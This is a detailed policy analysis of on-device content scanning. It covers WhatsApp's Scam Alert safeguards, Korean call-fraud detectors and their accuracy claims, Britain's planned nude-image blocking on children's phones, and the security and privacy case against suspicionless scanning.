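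When the downloaded model flags a message from someone outside the user's contacts, WhatsApp pauses the chat. A warning shows where the sender appears to be writing from and which groups the two share. The user can block and report the sender, or continue the chat. The sender does not see the warning. If the user marks the chat as trusted, Scam Alert stops flagging it, and the user can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received to help improve the model.

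So far this resembles Google's feature, but Meta did an unusual amount to let outsiders check it. Meta can replace the model at any time without updating the app, which helps it keep up with new scams but could also help it, or a government, repurpose the model.

Suppose a government secretly ordered Meta to send one journalist a model that scans for discussion of a leak. Before phones can download any version of the model, Meta has to compute a cryptographic hash of each of the model's files and list the hashes in a manifest. Cloudflare, a separate internet company, signs a hash of the manifest with a key that Meta does not hold. The signed entry goes into a public ledger. Meta can add entries to the ledger, but nobody can alter or remove them. The journalist's phone checks Cloudflare's signature, looks for a recent entry in the ledger and compares the downloaded files with the hashes. If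 any check fails, the phone does not load the model. The journalist's version would therefore have to appear in the ledger, where anyone could see that an extra version existed.

Meta would also struggle to deliver that version to the right phone. The phone requests a model through a relay run by a third party. The relay cannot read the request, and Meta's server, which can, sees the relay's internet address instead of the phone's. The phone also presents an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose copy it is. When Meta compares versions of the model, each phone picks its own group at random. The groups must have a minimum size, and Meta cannot shrink them later.

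However, the ledger cannot show what a model flags, because a hash identifies a file without revealing what it does. A model that flagged political messages as well as scams would not stand out. To check for this, outsiders need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it scores a message. Meta says it publishes them, but according to the detailed description, the ledger contains hashes, and the weights go to experienced researchers in Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws. These researchers can run their own messages through the model and see what it flags. Such tests can uncover an unwanted target if somebody tries the right messages, but they cannot rule out every hidden one.

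Users can also turn on a log in the app that records which messages the model flagged, whether a warning appeared and which version of the model was running. A user who found harmless political messages in the log would have good reason to be suspicious.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the phone, with no automatic reports | Meta reading messages in order to check them | Later versions of the app behave the same way |
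| Signed public ledger | Secret versions of the model | Somebody watches the ledger and investigates unexpected entries |
| Anonymous download and random groups | Sending a special model to a chosen person | The relay and Meta do not combine what they know |
| Weights for researchers | Quietly training the model to look for something else | Researchers test for the right things, and Meta admits independent ones |
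| Log in the app | Hiding the model's decisions from the user | The app records them honestly |
| Noisy, combined counts | Linking a warning to a person | The protected servers are secure |

The first row matters most. The ledger records versions of the model but not of WhatsApp, which decides what happens to a flag. A future update to the app could therefore send flags to a server without changing the model. Meta gave outside researchers an early Android version so they could confirm that no message content left the phone, and it points out that researchers can examine the app's compiled code. This is a real check, but somebody has to repeat it for every update. An update that reported users might run for some time before anybody noticed.

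### The counts that leave the phone

Meta also wants to know whether the warnings work. The phone counts how many warnings it has shown and how often the user trusted the sender or blocked and reported them. At random times, it encrypts these counts and sends them through a relay to a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose running program the phone can verify. That program adds up the counts from many phones, discards the individual counts, withholds totals with too few contributors and adds random noise, so WhatsApp receives only noisy totals.

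The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The limit is called ε (epsilon). Apart from a small allowance called δ, no result may be more than e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. At ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. If each phone could add at most ten warnings to the total, the simplest kind of noise would need a standard deviation of about 14 to meet this limit. That would hide one person's contribution but make almost no difference to a total of 50,000 warnings. Meta's August description gives no value for ε, though the company promises to show it to users in the app.

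Meta's stated principle is that not even the fact of a detection reaches its servers unless the user reports it. This is not quite literally true, because detections contribute to the totals. The design hides who received each warning. Meta acknowledges that the guarantees of trusted execution environments "are not absolute", and says this is why it uses the relay and other defences.

### South Korea's call detectors

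South Korea has gone furthest with fraud detection on calls, and its government helped build it. In June 2024, six agencies agreed to give companies recordings of real scam calls, which victims had supplied to the financial regulator, to train AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*. The National Forensic Service planned to transcribe about 21,000 of them and remove personal details before passing them to SK Telecom, a carrier. SK Telecom planned to alert the user "or their family", so even this early design did not necessarily keep the warning private.

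LG Uplus launched its detector in November 2024, and KT, another carrier, followed in January 2025. Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026) reports that the science ministry has had detection built into Samsung's phone app and the three main carriers' apps since December 2025. Samsung's version analyses calls from unknown numbers and has two levels of warning, for suspected and detected scams. According to the ministry, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year*, all four companies analyse conversations on the device.

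In early July 2025, the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), cleared a system from KT and LG Uplus that identifies phone numbers used by scammers (Lee, 2025, *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model*). That approval did not concern the content of calls. At the end of July, KT released a version that also compares the caller's voice with recordings of known fraudsters. For this, KT used a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try a service that existing rules might not clearly allow. Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* describes the release as the first commercial use of the technology after a review by the regulator. PIPC presents the sandbox case as an example of how it reduces legal uncertainty for AI companies.

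The label "on-device" may be true of one feature but not of the whole app. In December 2025, after a leak of call information, LG Uplus disclosed that its call app sent conversation text to a server to produce summaries and, with the customer's consent, stored the summaries for up to six months. The app's fraud detector did run on the phone, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*. A customer who had heard only that the app used on-device AI could easily have assumed that everything stayed on the phone.

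### How accurate are the warnings?

Google and Meta have published no accuracy figures for these detectors. Google says, without giving numbers, that Gemini Nano did better than its other models in tests and that its alerts made trial users more cautious. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) cites an outside evaluation from October that ranks Android's built-in scam protection highest. A Google-funded comparison by the security firm Leviathan, from February 2025, covered only features that are on by default, so it left out scam detection for calls.

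The Korean carriers have published more, though less than their percentages suggest.

| Detector | Reported accuracy | What the figure covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, calls and messages | None | – | Everything |
| WhatsApp Scam Alert | None | – | Everything |
| KT, first two months of 2025 service | 90.3% | 1,528 flagged calls | Missed scams; share of innocent calls flagged |
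| KT, first half of 2025 | 91.6% | 14.6 million calls analysed | What KT counted as accurate |
| LG Uplus | 95% | Not stated | Design and size of the test |

KT's early figure is the most informative. It seems to be the precision, meaning the share of flagged calls that really were scams, which would mean about 1,380 of the 1,528 calls were scams and 148 were not. But KT linked only 392 calls, about a quarter of those flagged, to a number on the police blacklist or to somebody impersonating the police or prosecutors, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. KT did not explain how it had confirmed the other scams. The evidence therefore firmly supports a precision of only about 26%, though the true value may be as high as 90%. KT admitted to false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debts. Commsrisk's *False Positives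 for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* welcomed the admission but noted that KT gave no figure for how often they happened.

KT's estimate that it had prevented 16 billion won in losses is 392 multiplied by the average loss per case, 41 million won. It assumes that all 392 callers would have succeeded without the warning and that every warning worked. Many people hang up on fraudsters anyway, so the estimate is almost certainly too high.

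The later figure of 91.6% is harder to interpret. It is more likely to be precision again, measured on a much smaller number of flagged calls, than accuracy across all 14.6 million calls. At 91.6% accuracy, KT's software would have misclassified about 1.2 million calls. Software that never gave a warning would probably have done better, since the great majority of calls are innocent.

LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy for its scam-call detector, but that figure is unlikely to describe everyday calls. The company says the detector flags about 2,000 suspicious calls a month. If it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent calls, it would produce 2,000 false alarms from 40,000 calls, which is very few for a national carrier. The 95% probably comes from a test set with a high share of scam recordings. Accuracy on such a set is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how many of a user's warnings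 will be right.

WhatsApp's counts will not establish how well the model detects scams, even if Meta publishes them. Meta wants to use them to track false positives, but calculating a false-positive rate requires the number of innocent messages the model checked, which Meta does not collect. The counts can at best indicate precision, the share of warnings that were correct, as judged by users. A victim who already believes the scammer may mark the chat as trusted, which would look like a false alarm in the totals. The counts also omit scams the model misses, because those produce no warning.

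Voice phishing has fallen in South Korea, and the detectors may well have contributed, but national crime figures don't show by how much. From October 2025 to July 2026, police recorded 12,554 cases, 39.9% fewer than in the same months a year earlier, and losses fell by 43.2% to 632.4 billion won. Money Today lists several other measures from the same period, including a system that suspends suspicious phone numbers within ten minutes and has blocked more than 115,000 of them. The year-on-year fall also began in October, two months before detection came to Samsung's phone app.

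### Whittaker's objection

Google first demonstrated scam detection for calls in May 2024. The next day, *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* (Lomas, 2024) quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, who called the feature "incredibly dangerous" because it prepares the way for centralised scanning on every device. She argued that software that detects patterns associated with scams could soon detect patterns associated with seeking an abortion, helping LGBTQ people or exposing wrongdoing at a technology company. A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, *More on Google listening to phone calls*, added that governments and courts could order Google to listen for such things and notify the authorities.

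The technical part of this objection is sound. Building a model that can follow a conversation on a phone in real time is difficult, but once it exists, sending its results elsewhere is easy. A company that already runs such a model can still refuse a government's demand for a search, but it can no longer say the search is impossible.

Google replies that its call analysis is local and optional. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi defended the feature on similar grounds in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). He thought the experts in Lomas's article were unusually one-sided about a purely local model that, according to Google, was not designed to send data to the company or the police. Meta responded two years later with the ledger and the other checks, which make some changes of purpose visible. Google's help page offers no comparable way to check which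 model a Pixel is running.

Google still describes its call detector as a warning for the user alone. In South Korea, however, a bank arranged to be alerted too. KT launched its detector in January 2025, and by the end of March K Bank had announced that it would receive an automatic alert whenever a customer using KT's app took a suspicious call, according to Asia Business Daily's *K Bank Prevents Voice Phishing Damage with AI*. The bank can then contact the customer, or delay or block a transfer. In May, KT signed an agreement with the country's banking federation to extend the idea.

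Customers agree to KT's analysis in advance, and the alerts may save them from serious financial loss. A victim under a fraudster's influence may ignore a warning on the screen, but the bank can still stop the transfer. However, the alert now leaves the phone, and whoever receives it can overrule the user. Whittaker was right that it is a short step from warning to reporting. She was more worried that the scanning would be redirected at other targets, but the Korean systems still look only for fraud.

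The pressure to share is growing, though. Since 4 August 2026, a Korean law has allowed carriers to pass their own data on suspected fraud to banks and investigators. The carriers began with around 100 items, such as suspicious phone numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*. The financial regulator also supports a bill to introduce strict liability for losses from such fraud. If banks bore that liability, they would have good reason to insist that customers share their phones' warnings, which would make consent much less meaningful.

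### The other person on the call

The owner of the phone can agree to the analysis of a call, but nobody has asked the caller. Defenders of fraud detection can reply that anybody who speaks to a stranger risks the stranger making notes, repeating the conversation or letting a friend listen in. If the software keeps nothing and alerts only the phone's owner, the caller loses very little.

The Pixel's beep gives callers some notice, but not everyone will know what it means, and a fraudster who does know can change tactics. WhatsApp gives the sender no sign that a model is checking their messages. Not scanning contacts protects friends and family, but the software may still analyse the words of a source who contacts a journalist from a new number, or a patient who calls a counsellor for the first time.

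The beep may also be legally insufficient. US federal law generally lets one participant in a call consent to its recording, while California and several other states require everybody's consent for confidential calls. It is less clear how these rules apply to software that analyses speech and immediately discards it. The Privacy Forum post warned that Google was blurring the line between strict wiretapping laws and the looser rules for data on computers.

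The caller's interest becomes stronger once the software does more than warn the user. KT's voice matching compares callers' voices with those of known criminals without the callers' consent. If a flag then goes to a bank, a mistake can also affect the caller. A debt collector with a legitimate claim, the kind of caller KT's software has wrongly flagged, may not be paid.

Phones can stop some fraud without analysing anybody's speech. Pogorelec describes a feature Google is developing with several banks that uses the phone's banking app to check whether the bank placed an incoming call. If it did not, Android ends the call and alerts the user. This works only against people who impersonate a participating bank, so it cannot replace a model that detects fake job offers or romances.

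## The case for blocking nude images across the whole phone

A warning protects only people who heed it. A 15-year-old being blackmailed into sending a nude picture may tap past one, just as a fraud victim may stay on the line. Supporters of blocking want the phone to prevent its user from taking, sending or viewing nude pictures. Nobody else would learn what had been blocked. The British Home Office promised "no data collection, no monitoring and no reporting", according to The Record's *UK gives big tech 3 months to create device controls*.

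Supporters mainly argue that a block on a child's phone could prevent an abuse image from being made, while a list of known images helps only after somebody has recorded the abuse and passed the recording on. The National Crime Agency, which leads Britain's fight against serious and organised crime, welcomed device controls for this reason. Prevention would also reduce the workload of investigators, who already struggle to keep up. In a House of Lords debate in March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson spoke of tens of millions of referrals of suspected online abuse a year. Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, said tens of thousands of investigations were outstanding.

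Supporters have a good reason to leave reporting out of the plan. In Britain an indecent picture of anyone under 18 is illegal, even if that person took it. A phone that reported every such picture would often report a child to the police. According to the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, 52% of child sexual abuse and exploitation cases involve children aged 10 to 17 offending against other children. Barnardo's, a charity that supports the plan, asked in the same announcement for a focus on "protecting children, not criminalising them".

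### What iPhones and Android phones do now

Apple's Communication Safety checks pictures in Messages when a child receives them or chooses them to send, and it also covers FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app. The phone blurs a picture if its nudity score is above a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more nudity but also blur more beach photos.

The child sees the blurred picture, a warning and several options, such as getting help, messaging a trusted adult or looking anyway. Parents can turn the feature off, but they get no report of what it has blurred. Apple had announced in August 2021 that it would alert parents if a child under 13 opened or sent a nude picture despite the warning. Critics objected that this could out gay children to hostile parents, and Apple dropped the alerts before releasing the feature that December.

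*Scanning the Screen*, a policy analysis by privacyx, recounts that Apple introduced age checks for iPhone and iPad users in the UK in April 2026. People who have not proved that they are over 18 now get the safety features by default, whatever their real age. On 8 June, Apple announced the extension of these features to gore and violence.

In the Google Messages app, Google's Sensitive Content Warnings blur incoming pictures that may contain nudity and warn users before they send or forward one. The warnings are on by default for users under 18 and optional for adults. As on the iPhone, a teenager can continue past the warning.

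Apple says its feature now works with some other companies' apps, but those companies have to build it in. In September, neither Apple nor Google blocked the taking or sending of nude pictures across the whole phone, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. Some devices also run software too old for these features. privacyx cites a *New Scientist* article by Chris Stokel-Walker, who estimated that this affects about 10% of the relevant Apple devices worldwide and 5% of Android devices.

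### The British ultimatum

In December 2025 the British government published a strategy on violence against women and girls. Ministers wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, but the strategy did not press companies to install blocking tools. It said only that the government was "working constructively with companies" (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK strategy avoids urging tech firms to add device-level nudity-blocking tools*).

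On 8 June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple, Google and other companies three months to act. Otherwise the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives. The demand covered smartphones and tablets already in use as well as new ones. A minister told Parliament that the protections should work in the camera, messaging apps, search functions and file sharing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026).

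Three months later the culture secretary told the Commons what the companies had offered. They had made it harder for children to share nude pictures and made progress on "blocking – not blurring", said Nandy, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, but their proposals did "not meet the scale of this crisis". She announced a law. The UK government published three principles for it:

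- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, and the block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- Only an adult who has proved their age through a robust check should be able to lift the block.

Nandy also wants apps to prevent children who use them from seeing or sharing nudity. *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that officials had been told to start drafting the bill but had no timetable. No bill appears to have followed by early December. The government says it will reconsider whether it needs one if the companies build the protections themselves.

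A phone-wide block would be easier to build for pictures taken or stored on the phone than for incoming ones. Apps normally get pictures from the camera through the phone's operating system, so a filter there could cover many apps at once. The operating system could also check a stored photo when an app asks to open it. But an encrypted app decrypts incoming pictures itself, so the operating system would have to inspect what the app puts on the screen, or the app would have to submit each picture for checking. Requiring apps to submit pictures would help to close this gap.

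Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued in the March debate that blocking does not require platforms to compromise end-to-end encryption, because the phone checks a picture before anyone shares it. The picture would stay encrypted between the phones, but the sender and recipient would no longer decide alone whether it gets through.

The blog post *Children's phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026), from the security company Malwarebytes, doubted that the software existed. The government's counterexample is HarmBlock, a product from the British company SafeToNet that blocks nude content and stops the camera from taking nude pictures of a child. SafeToNet's chairman calls it proven and tamper-proof. privacyx points out that it works only on Android, and the government's announcement gives no error rates for it. HarmBlock is evidence that somebody can build such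 a filter, but not that it works well enough for every phone in the country.

### Lord Nash's amendment

Lord Nash had first proposed a different block earlier in the year, in Amendment 93 to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill (UK Parliament, *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Third Marshalled List of Amendments*). In January he told the Lords that he was having constructive talks with ministers and would not push the amendment to a vote, according to Westminster Brief.

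He returned in March with Amendment 239A to the Crime and Policing Bill. It would have given the government 12 months to require "tamper-proof system software" on every smartphone and tablet supplied in the UK. The software would have had to be "highly effective" at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material, including live streams. Manufacturers, importers and distributors who failed to comply would have faced enforcement under a 2022 law on the security of connected products. Ministers could later have added other kinds of device, and both Houses of Parliament would have had to approve the regulations.

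The new version added a privacy clause to the January text. The clause required software that does not identify the user and "cannot be used to, collect, retain, copy or transmit any data" outside the device (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Lord Nash, who declared that he invests in many technology companies, withdrew the amendment on 2 March without a vote, after Lord Hanson promised further meetings.

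Lord Hanson objected that the amendment was aimed mainly at offenders who view abuse images, and that current technology would recognise only the most extreme material or pictures of younger children. Lord Nash conceded that it is difficult to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and suggested starting with a lower age. The government's plan mostly avoids this problem because its filter only has to recognise nudity, and the phone already has a record of whether its user has proved they are an adult.

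The drawback of that solution is that an adult who passes the age check gets an unfiltered phone and can use it to film a child or watch a live stream of abuse. Lord Nash's software would have tried to stop both. Lord Hanson preferred to protect the child at the earliest point, and argued that fewer pictures from children would also leave offenders with less to collect.

| | Apple and Google today | Government plan | Amendment 239A |
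|---|---|---|---|
| Whose phones | Children's by default; in the UK, also iPhones of unverified adults | Everyone's until they prove they are adults | Everyone's |
| What the software looks for | Nudity; on Apple devices also gore and violence | Nudity | Child sexual abuse material |
| Where it works | Mainly the companies' own messaging and video apps | All features and apps | All recording, sending and viewing |
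| Result | Blur and warning; a parent's passcode for some younger children | Block | Block |
| Who can lift it | The teenager, or a younger child's parent | A verified adult | Nobody |
| Ban on sending data | Company policy | Ministers' promise | In the text of the law |

### What the 91% figure measures

The statistic ministers cite most comes from the IWF, which found "self-generated" content in 91% of the reports of child sexual abuse material it confirmed in 2024. "Self-generated" means that no abuser was physically present when the content was recorded. Many of the children recorded had been groomed or blackmailed over chat or video calls. The IWF considers the term misleading because it seems to blame the child.

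Nandy told the Commons that 91% of "these images" were self-generated. That is a much stronger claim than one about reports, and almost certainly wrong. A report usually concerns a web page, which may contain many pictures, and one self-generated picture is enough for the whole report to count. The Internet Watch Foundation's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026) gives 2025 figures for both reports and files. Of 311,610 reports, 85% contained at least one self-generated image or video, but such material made up only 25% of the individual images and 45% of the videos, or about 27% of all files.

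Even so, that was 140,276 images and videos in one year, and 18% of them were in the most extreme legal category. A filter on children's cameras would therefore address a common form of abuse. The IWF's figures don't show how much of it a British law would prevent, because they cover material from all over the world and do not separate phones from laptops and webcams, which the June plan did not cover. A camera filter also cannot remove pictures that already exist. There were 266,397 reports with self-generated content but far fewer individual files, so the same pictures evidently keep turning up on new pages.

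The figures on blackmail are closer to measuring what the plan could change. Report Remove, a service through which young people in the UK can report nude pictures of themselves, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. It received more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Part of the increase may be because more children know about the service. If a blackmailer's threat depends on a picture from the victim's own phone, a block prevents the threat. It does nothing against a blackmailer who uses AI to turn an ordinary photo into a nude one. In the March debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited an IWF warning of a 380% increase in confirmed cases of AI-generated abuse imagery.

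### Proof of age for an unfiltered phone

The plan is meant to protect children, but the filter would be on for everyone who has not proved they are an adult. A 40-year-old who lives alone would have to pass an age check before taking or receiving a legal nude picture. Signal, quoted by privacyx, says that making people prove their age or accept scanning in order to communicate is "a perilous proposition". The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, calls the check a "digital ID checkpoint", and the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch makes a similar criticism.

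The Home Office's promise of no data collection can apply to the filter, but it is hard to see how it could apply fully to the age check, because somebody has to examine a bank card, an identity document or a face. Supporters can reply that the phone needs to store only whether the user is over 18, and that the company can delete the evidence after the check. They can also point out that British law already requires age checks on pornography sites. But adults can avoid those sites far more easily than they can avoid having a phone.

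Age checks also make mistakes in both directions. An adult without suitable documents may be stuck with the filter, and a child may borrow a parent's phone or inherit an old one on which the parent has already lifted the block. privacyx supports the idea of on-device protection but expects that age checks will sometimes fail, and warns against treating the plan as a complete solution. The government's first principle uses the word "impossible", which is more than any such system could deliver.

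### Holiday photos and pictures for the doctor

Apple and Google have raised the problem of phones blocking ordinary pictures, such as holiday photos or a picture for a doctor, according to a *Telegraph* report cited by The Next Web. A more accurate classifier might stop blocking photos of people in swimsuits, but it would not help when the classifier has correctly detected nudity in a legitimate picture, such as a teenager's picture of a genital rash for a doctor, a nude in an art lesson, or a 17-year-old mother's photo of herself breastfeeding.

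In the March debate Lord Nash said that the hard part was reaching 99% accuracy with a false-positive rate under 1%. Those targets were for detecting abuse material, but they give an idea of how many mistakes a nudity blocker might make. If a child's phone checked 500 innocent pictures a day in chats, search results and apps, a 1% false-positive rate would mean five wrongly blocked every day. On a ten-minute video call, software that checked one frame a second would make 600 checks and about six mistakes, probably in clusters. A 1% rate is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million error rate that Apple assumed for each photo in its abandoned scanner.

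Supporters can accept a far higher error rate than Apple could because a mistaken block doesn't involve a moderator or the police. An adult can lift the filter, and a parent can send the doctor a picture from their own phone. This argument is convincing for bath photos of a toddler, which a verified parent could take as before. It is weaker for a 16-year-old who wants medical advice without telling a parent, or who wants to document injuries after an assault. The September principles contain no exception for these cases. Parliament could add one, such as for health services, but people could then use any exempt app to get around the filter.

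### Control over the phone

To keep a determined teenager from removing the filter, a phone would have to keep its owner from removing it too. That is a bigger change on Android than on the iPhone, because Android is open-source and some owners replace the version that came with their phone. Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives in March, expected offenders to buy phones abroad or alter the software. To prevent such alterations, manufacturers would have to lock phones more tightly, and unverified owners could no longer install a system without the filter. Signal says the plan would also strengthen the market dominance of Apple, Google and Microsoft, because they supply the operating systems and would run the filter.

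Opponents also fear that a future government would add other categories. Adding one is technically easy and requires no new kind of phone, as Apple showed when it extended its own feature from nudity to gore and violence. Apple did so openly, and for children, so the example doesn't show that a government would abuse the filter. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer who favoured the technology, acknowledged in March that somebody could use it "against societal values". Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called scanning on the device "the least evil approach", but added that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages.

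Apple and Google don't reject the aim. Apple points to its existing protections and says it has given officials plans to strengthen them. Google says it is pleased with the progress so far but stresses privacy and access to information. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) takes a more impatient tone with the government. But the demands go beyond what Apple has built, because Apple's feature blurs nude images in some apps and the government wants them blocked in all apps.

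It is also unclear who would answer for the filter's mistakes. Data-protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. According to privacyx, a company might argue that it is not the controller if the data never leaves the phone. The legal scholars Dahi and Corrales Compagnucci argue that device makers often are controllers, because they determine how the phone processes the data. A law requiring the filter would at least give companies a clear legal basis for running it.

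### From a block to a report

Blocking and reporting can use the same detector, so a phone that blocks nude images would need only one change to report them too. After blocking a picture, it would also send a message identifying the account, perhaps with the picture attached. That would take little new code, since the phone already has an internet connection and is normally signed in to the user's account.

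The age check would make such a message more informative. A nudity flag from an adult's phone is weak evidence of a crime, but a nude picture just taken on a phone whose user is known to be 14 is quite likely to be illegal. If a government later wanted reports, the plan would already have supplied much of what it needed, though the first people reported would mostly be children.

Keeping silent also puts children at risk, because a blackmailer who fails with one child can move on to the next unnoticed. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, told the Lords in June that law enforcement "must happen in parallel", according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026).

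Lord Nash's privacy clause would have made it unlawful for the filter to send reports from the phone. Reporting would still have been technically possible, because the company that writes the operating system can change what the filter does in any update. But a company that received a secret request for reports could have cited the statute, and a minister who wanted them would have had to ask Parliament to change it. In June the government said that companies must act "without threatening privacy or collecting any data", but its three principles for the new law mention neither privacy nor data collection.

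## The case against scanning people who are not under suspicion

Opponents of suspicionless scanning accept that the police sometimes need to read private messages, but want them to find a suspect first. They do not think a promise or even a clause in a law can make a scanner on everybody's phone safe. Abelson and colleagues made the fullest technical case for this position in October 2021, two months after Apple announced its scanner. They looked for a design that would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people at undue risk, and concluded there was none.

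"Bugs in Our Pockets" compares scanning with bulk interception, but describes it as more intrusive than earlier plans to weaken encryption. Those plans would have exposed only what people sent, while a scanner could search everything stored on the phone after a small change of settings.

### Who could misuse a scanner

Security engineers judge a system by asking who might attack it and how much damage they could do. Abelson and colleagues worry about governments that have the legal power to change what a scanner looks for, and about people who lack that power, such as corrupt police officers, company employees, criminals and foreign spies. They also worry about people close to the phone's owner, such as a violent partner or controlling parent.

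A scanner gives outsiders more ways to get into a phone. The phone's owner has to trust the people who compile the list, everyone who supplies pictures to them, and the servers that deliver updates. An intelligence service looking for dissidents abroad could bribe or hack any of these. French and Dutch police used a similar method against EncroChat, an encrypted chat service popular with drug dealers, by getting its update server to deliver a doctored version of the app.

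A scanner would make it easier to spy on everybody. Supporters can rightly answer that this is already possible for anyone who controls the updates that phones install from Apple, Google and the messaging companies. But an attacker might only have to add an entry to the scanner's list, which outsiders may not inspect, rather than write spying software and get it onto the phone. Meredith Whittaker makes a similar point in Signal's *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance, Germany must stand firmly* (2025), arguing that hostile states would not have to break Signal's encryption because they could exploit the access that the law had given the scanner.

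An attacker could also use a scanner that works as intended. Abelson and colleagues report that people already harass journalists by sending them child sexual abuse material and then reporting them to the authorities. Automatic reporting could make this easier to do on a large scale. Levy and Robinson say a moderator would recognise crafted pictures as harmless, but that safeguard does not help here because the planted pictures are real abuse material.

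Most threats to children come from relatives, friends and classmates, not strangers. A child-protection scanner that alerts a parent may therefore alert the abuser. This objection applies to alerts sent to families, but not to reports that go only to a trained moderator.

If the scanner is part of one messaging app, offenders can move to another app, while most other people stay because their friends are there. A scanner in the operating system is much harder to avoid, but it could read everything, record passwords and switch on the microphone, and so could anyone who found a serious flaw in it. In 2009 China required a program called Green Dam on every PC sold in the country. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. A flaw in the program let any website a user visited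 take over the computer.

Apple's 2021 design had limited access to the phone, which made a disaster like Green Dam much less likely, but users could avoid scanning by turning off iCloud Photos. Green Dam was badly written, and Apple would surely have done better. But even a well-written scanner needs deep access to the phone if offenders are to be unable to avoid it.

### Rules for getting into a phone

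Abelson and colleagues also measure scanning against principles that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published in 2019. The group that wrote them included former senior officials of the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. It was discussing how police might unlock phones, but Abelson and colleagues apply the same tests to scanners:

- **Authorisation.** The police should need a legal process, such as a warrant, before they use the tool. A scanner that checks everybody runs before anyone has applied for one.
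- **Specificity.** A tool for opening one phone should be useless for searching all phones. A scanner built into every phone fails this test by design.
- **Focus.** The tool should not noticeably weaken security for people whom the police are not investigating. Even a scanner that stays dormant until a judge activates it fails, because attackers could exploit it on any phone.
- **Auditability.** Outsiders should be able to check how the police use the tool, and the owner should eventually learn of the search. This is hard when the law forbids publishing the pictures on the list.

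The first test adds little because it rests on the premise that every search needs a warrant, which is the point the two sides dispute. The third is more important, and it also counts against a compromise that sounds attractive, in which every phone has a scanner but only a court can turn it on.

### The scientists' letters

Cryptographers and security researchers have made similar objections to the EU's child-protection regulation in open letters. Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, counts five since 2023. More than 300 scientists from 32 countries had signed the first when it was released in July 2023. Ylva Johansson, then the EU commissioner responsible for the proposal, published a reply. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), who had helped launch the letter, complained that she had answered claims they had never made.

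The September 2025 letter responded to a draft that had narrowed the search to images and web links. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* reports that the signatories welcomed plans for faster removal of abuse material but still rejected the scanning. They wrote that on-device detection, however engineers build it, "inherently undermines the protections that end-to-end encryption is designed to guarantee" (quoted in Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, 2025). The letter later reached 617 signatories, according to CPO Magazine.

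That November the EU governments dropped compulsory detection on phones from their draft. A smaller group of experts welcomed this but opposed letting companies scan private messages voluntarily, heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts* reports. The 18 academics saw "high risks to society without clear benefits for children", according to Patrick Breyer's *EU ‘Chat Control’ Proposal Still Poses ‘High Risks’*.

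The latest letter from researchers opposing the EU's "Chat Control" proposal had 594 signatories on 1 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). A day later it had more than 650. The signatories want the authorities to analyse only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, never those of everyone on a service or in an area.

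The agreement of so many specialists is strong evidence on technical questions, such as whether offenders can evade a detector. It is weaker evidence on whether society should accept the remaining risks in order to find more abused children, because expertise in cryptography gives no one special authority on that question. Levy and Robinson's paper also shows that the profession is not unanimous.

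Civil-liberties groups also object on principle. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights organisations, argues that the proposal treats every internet user as a potential child abuser instead of concentrating on suspects. In 2023, more than 80 organisations signed a statement coordinated by EDRi (Statewatch, *Statement to EU countries*). Signal says it would rather leave the European market than build a scanner into its app. If it left, its users there would lose a service they chose for its privacy, even if the scanner would never have flagged them.

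### Is a checked message still end-to-end encrypted?

Supporters of scanning on the phone define end-to-end encryption differently from Signal. Supporters say that scanning leaves the encryption intact, while Signal says that it defeats the encryption's purpose.

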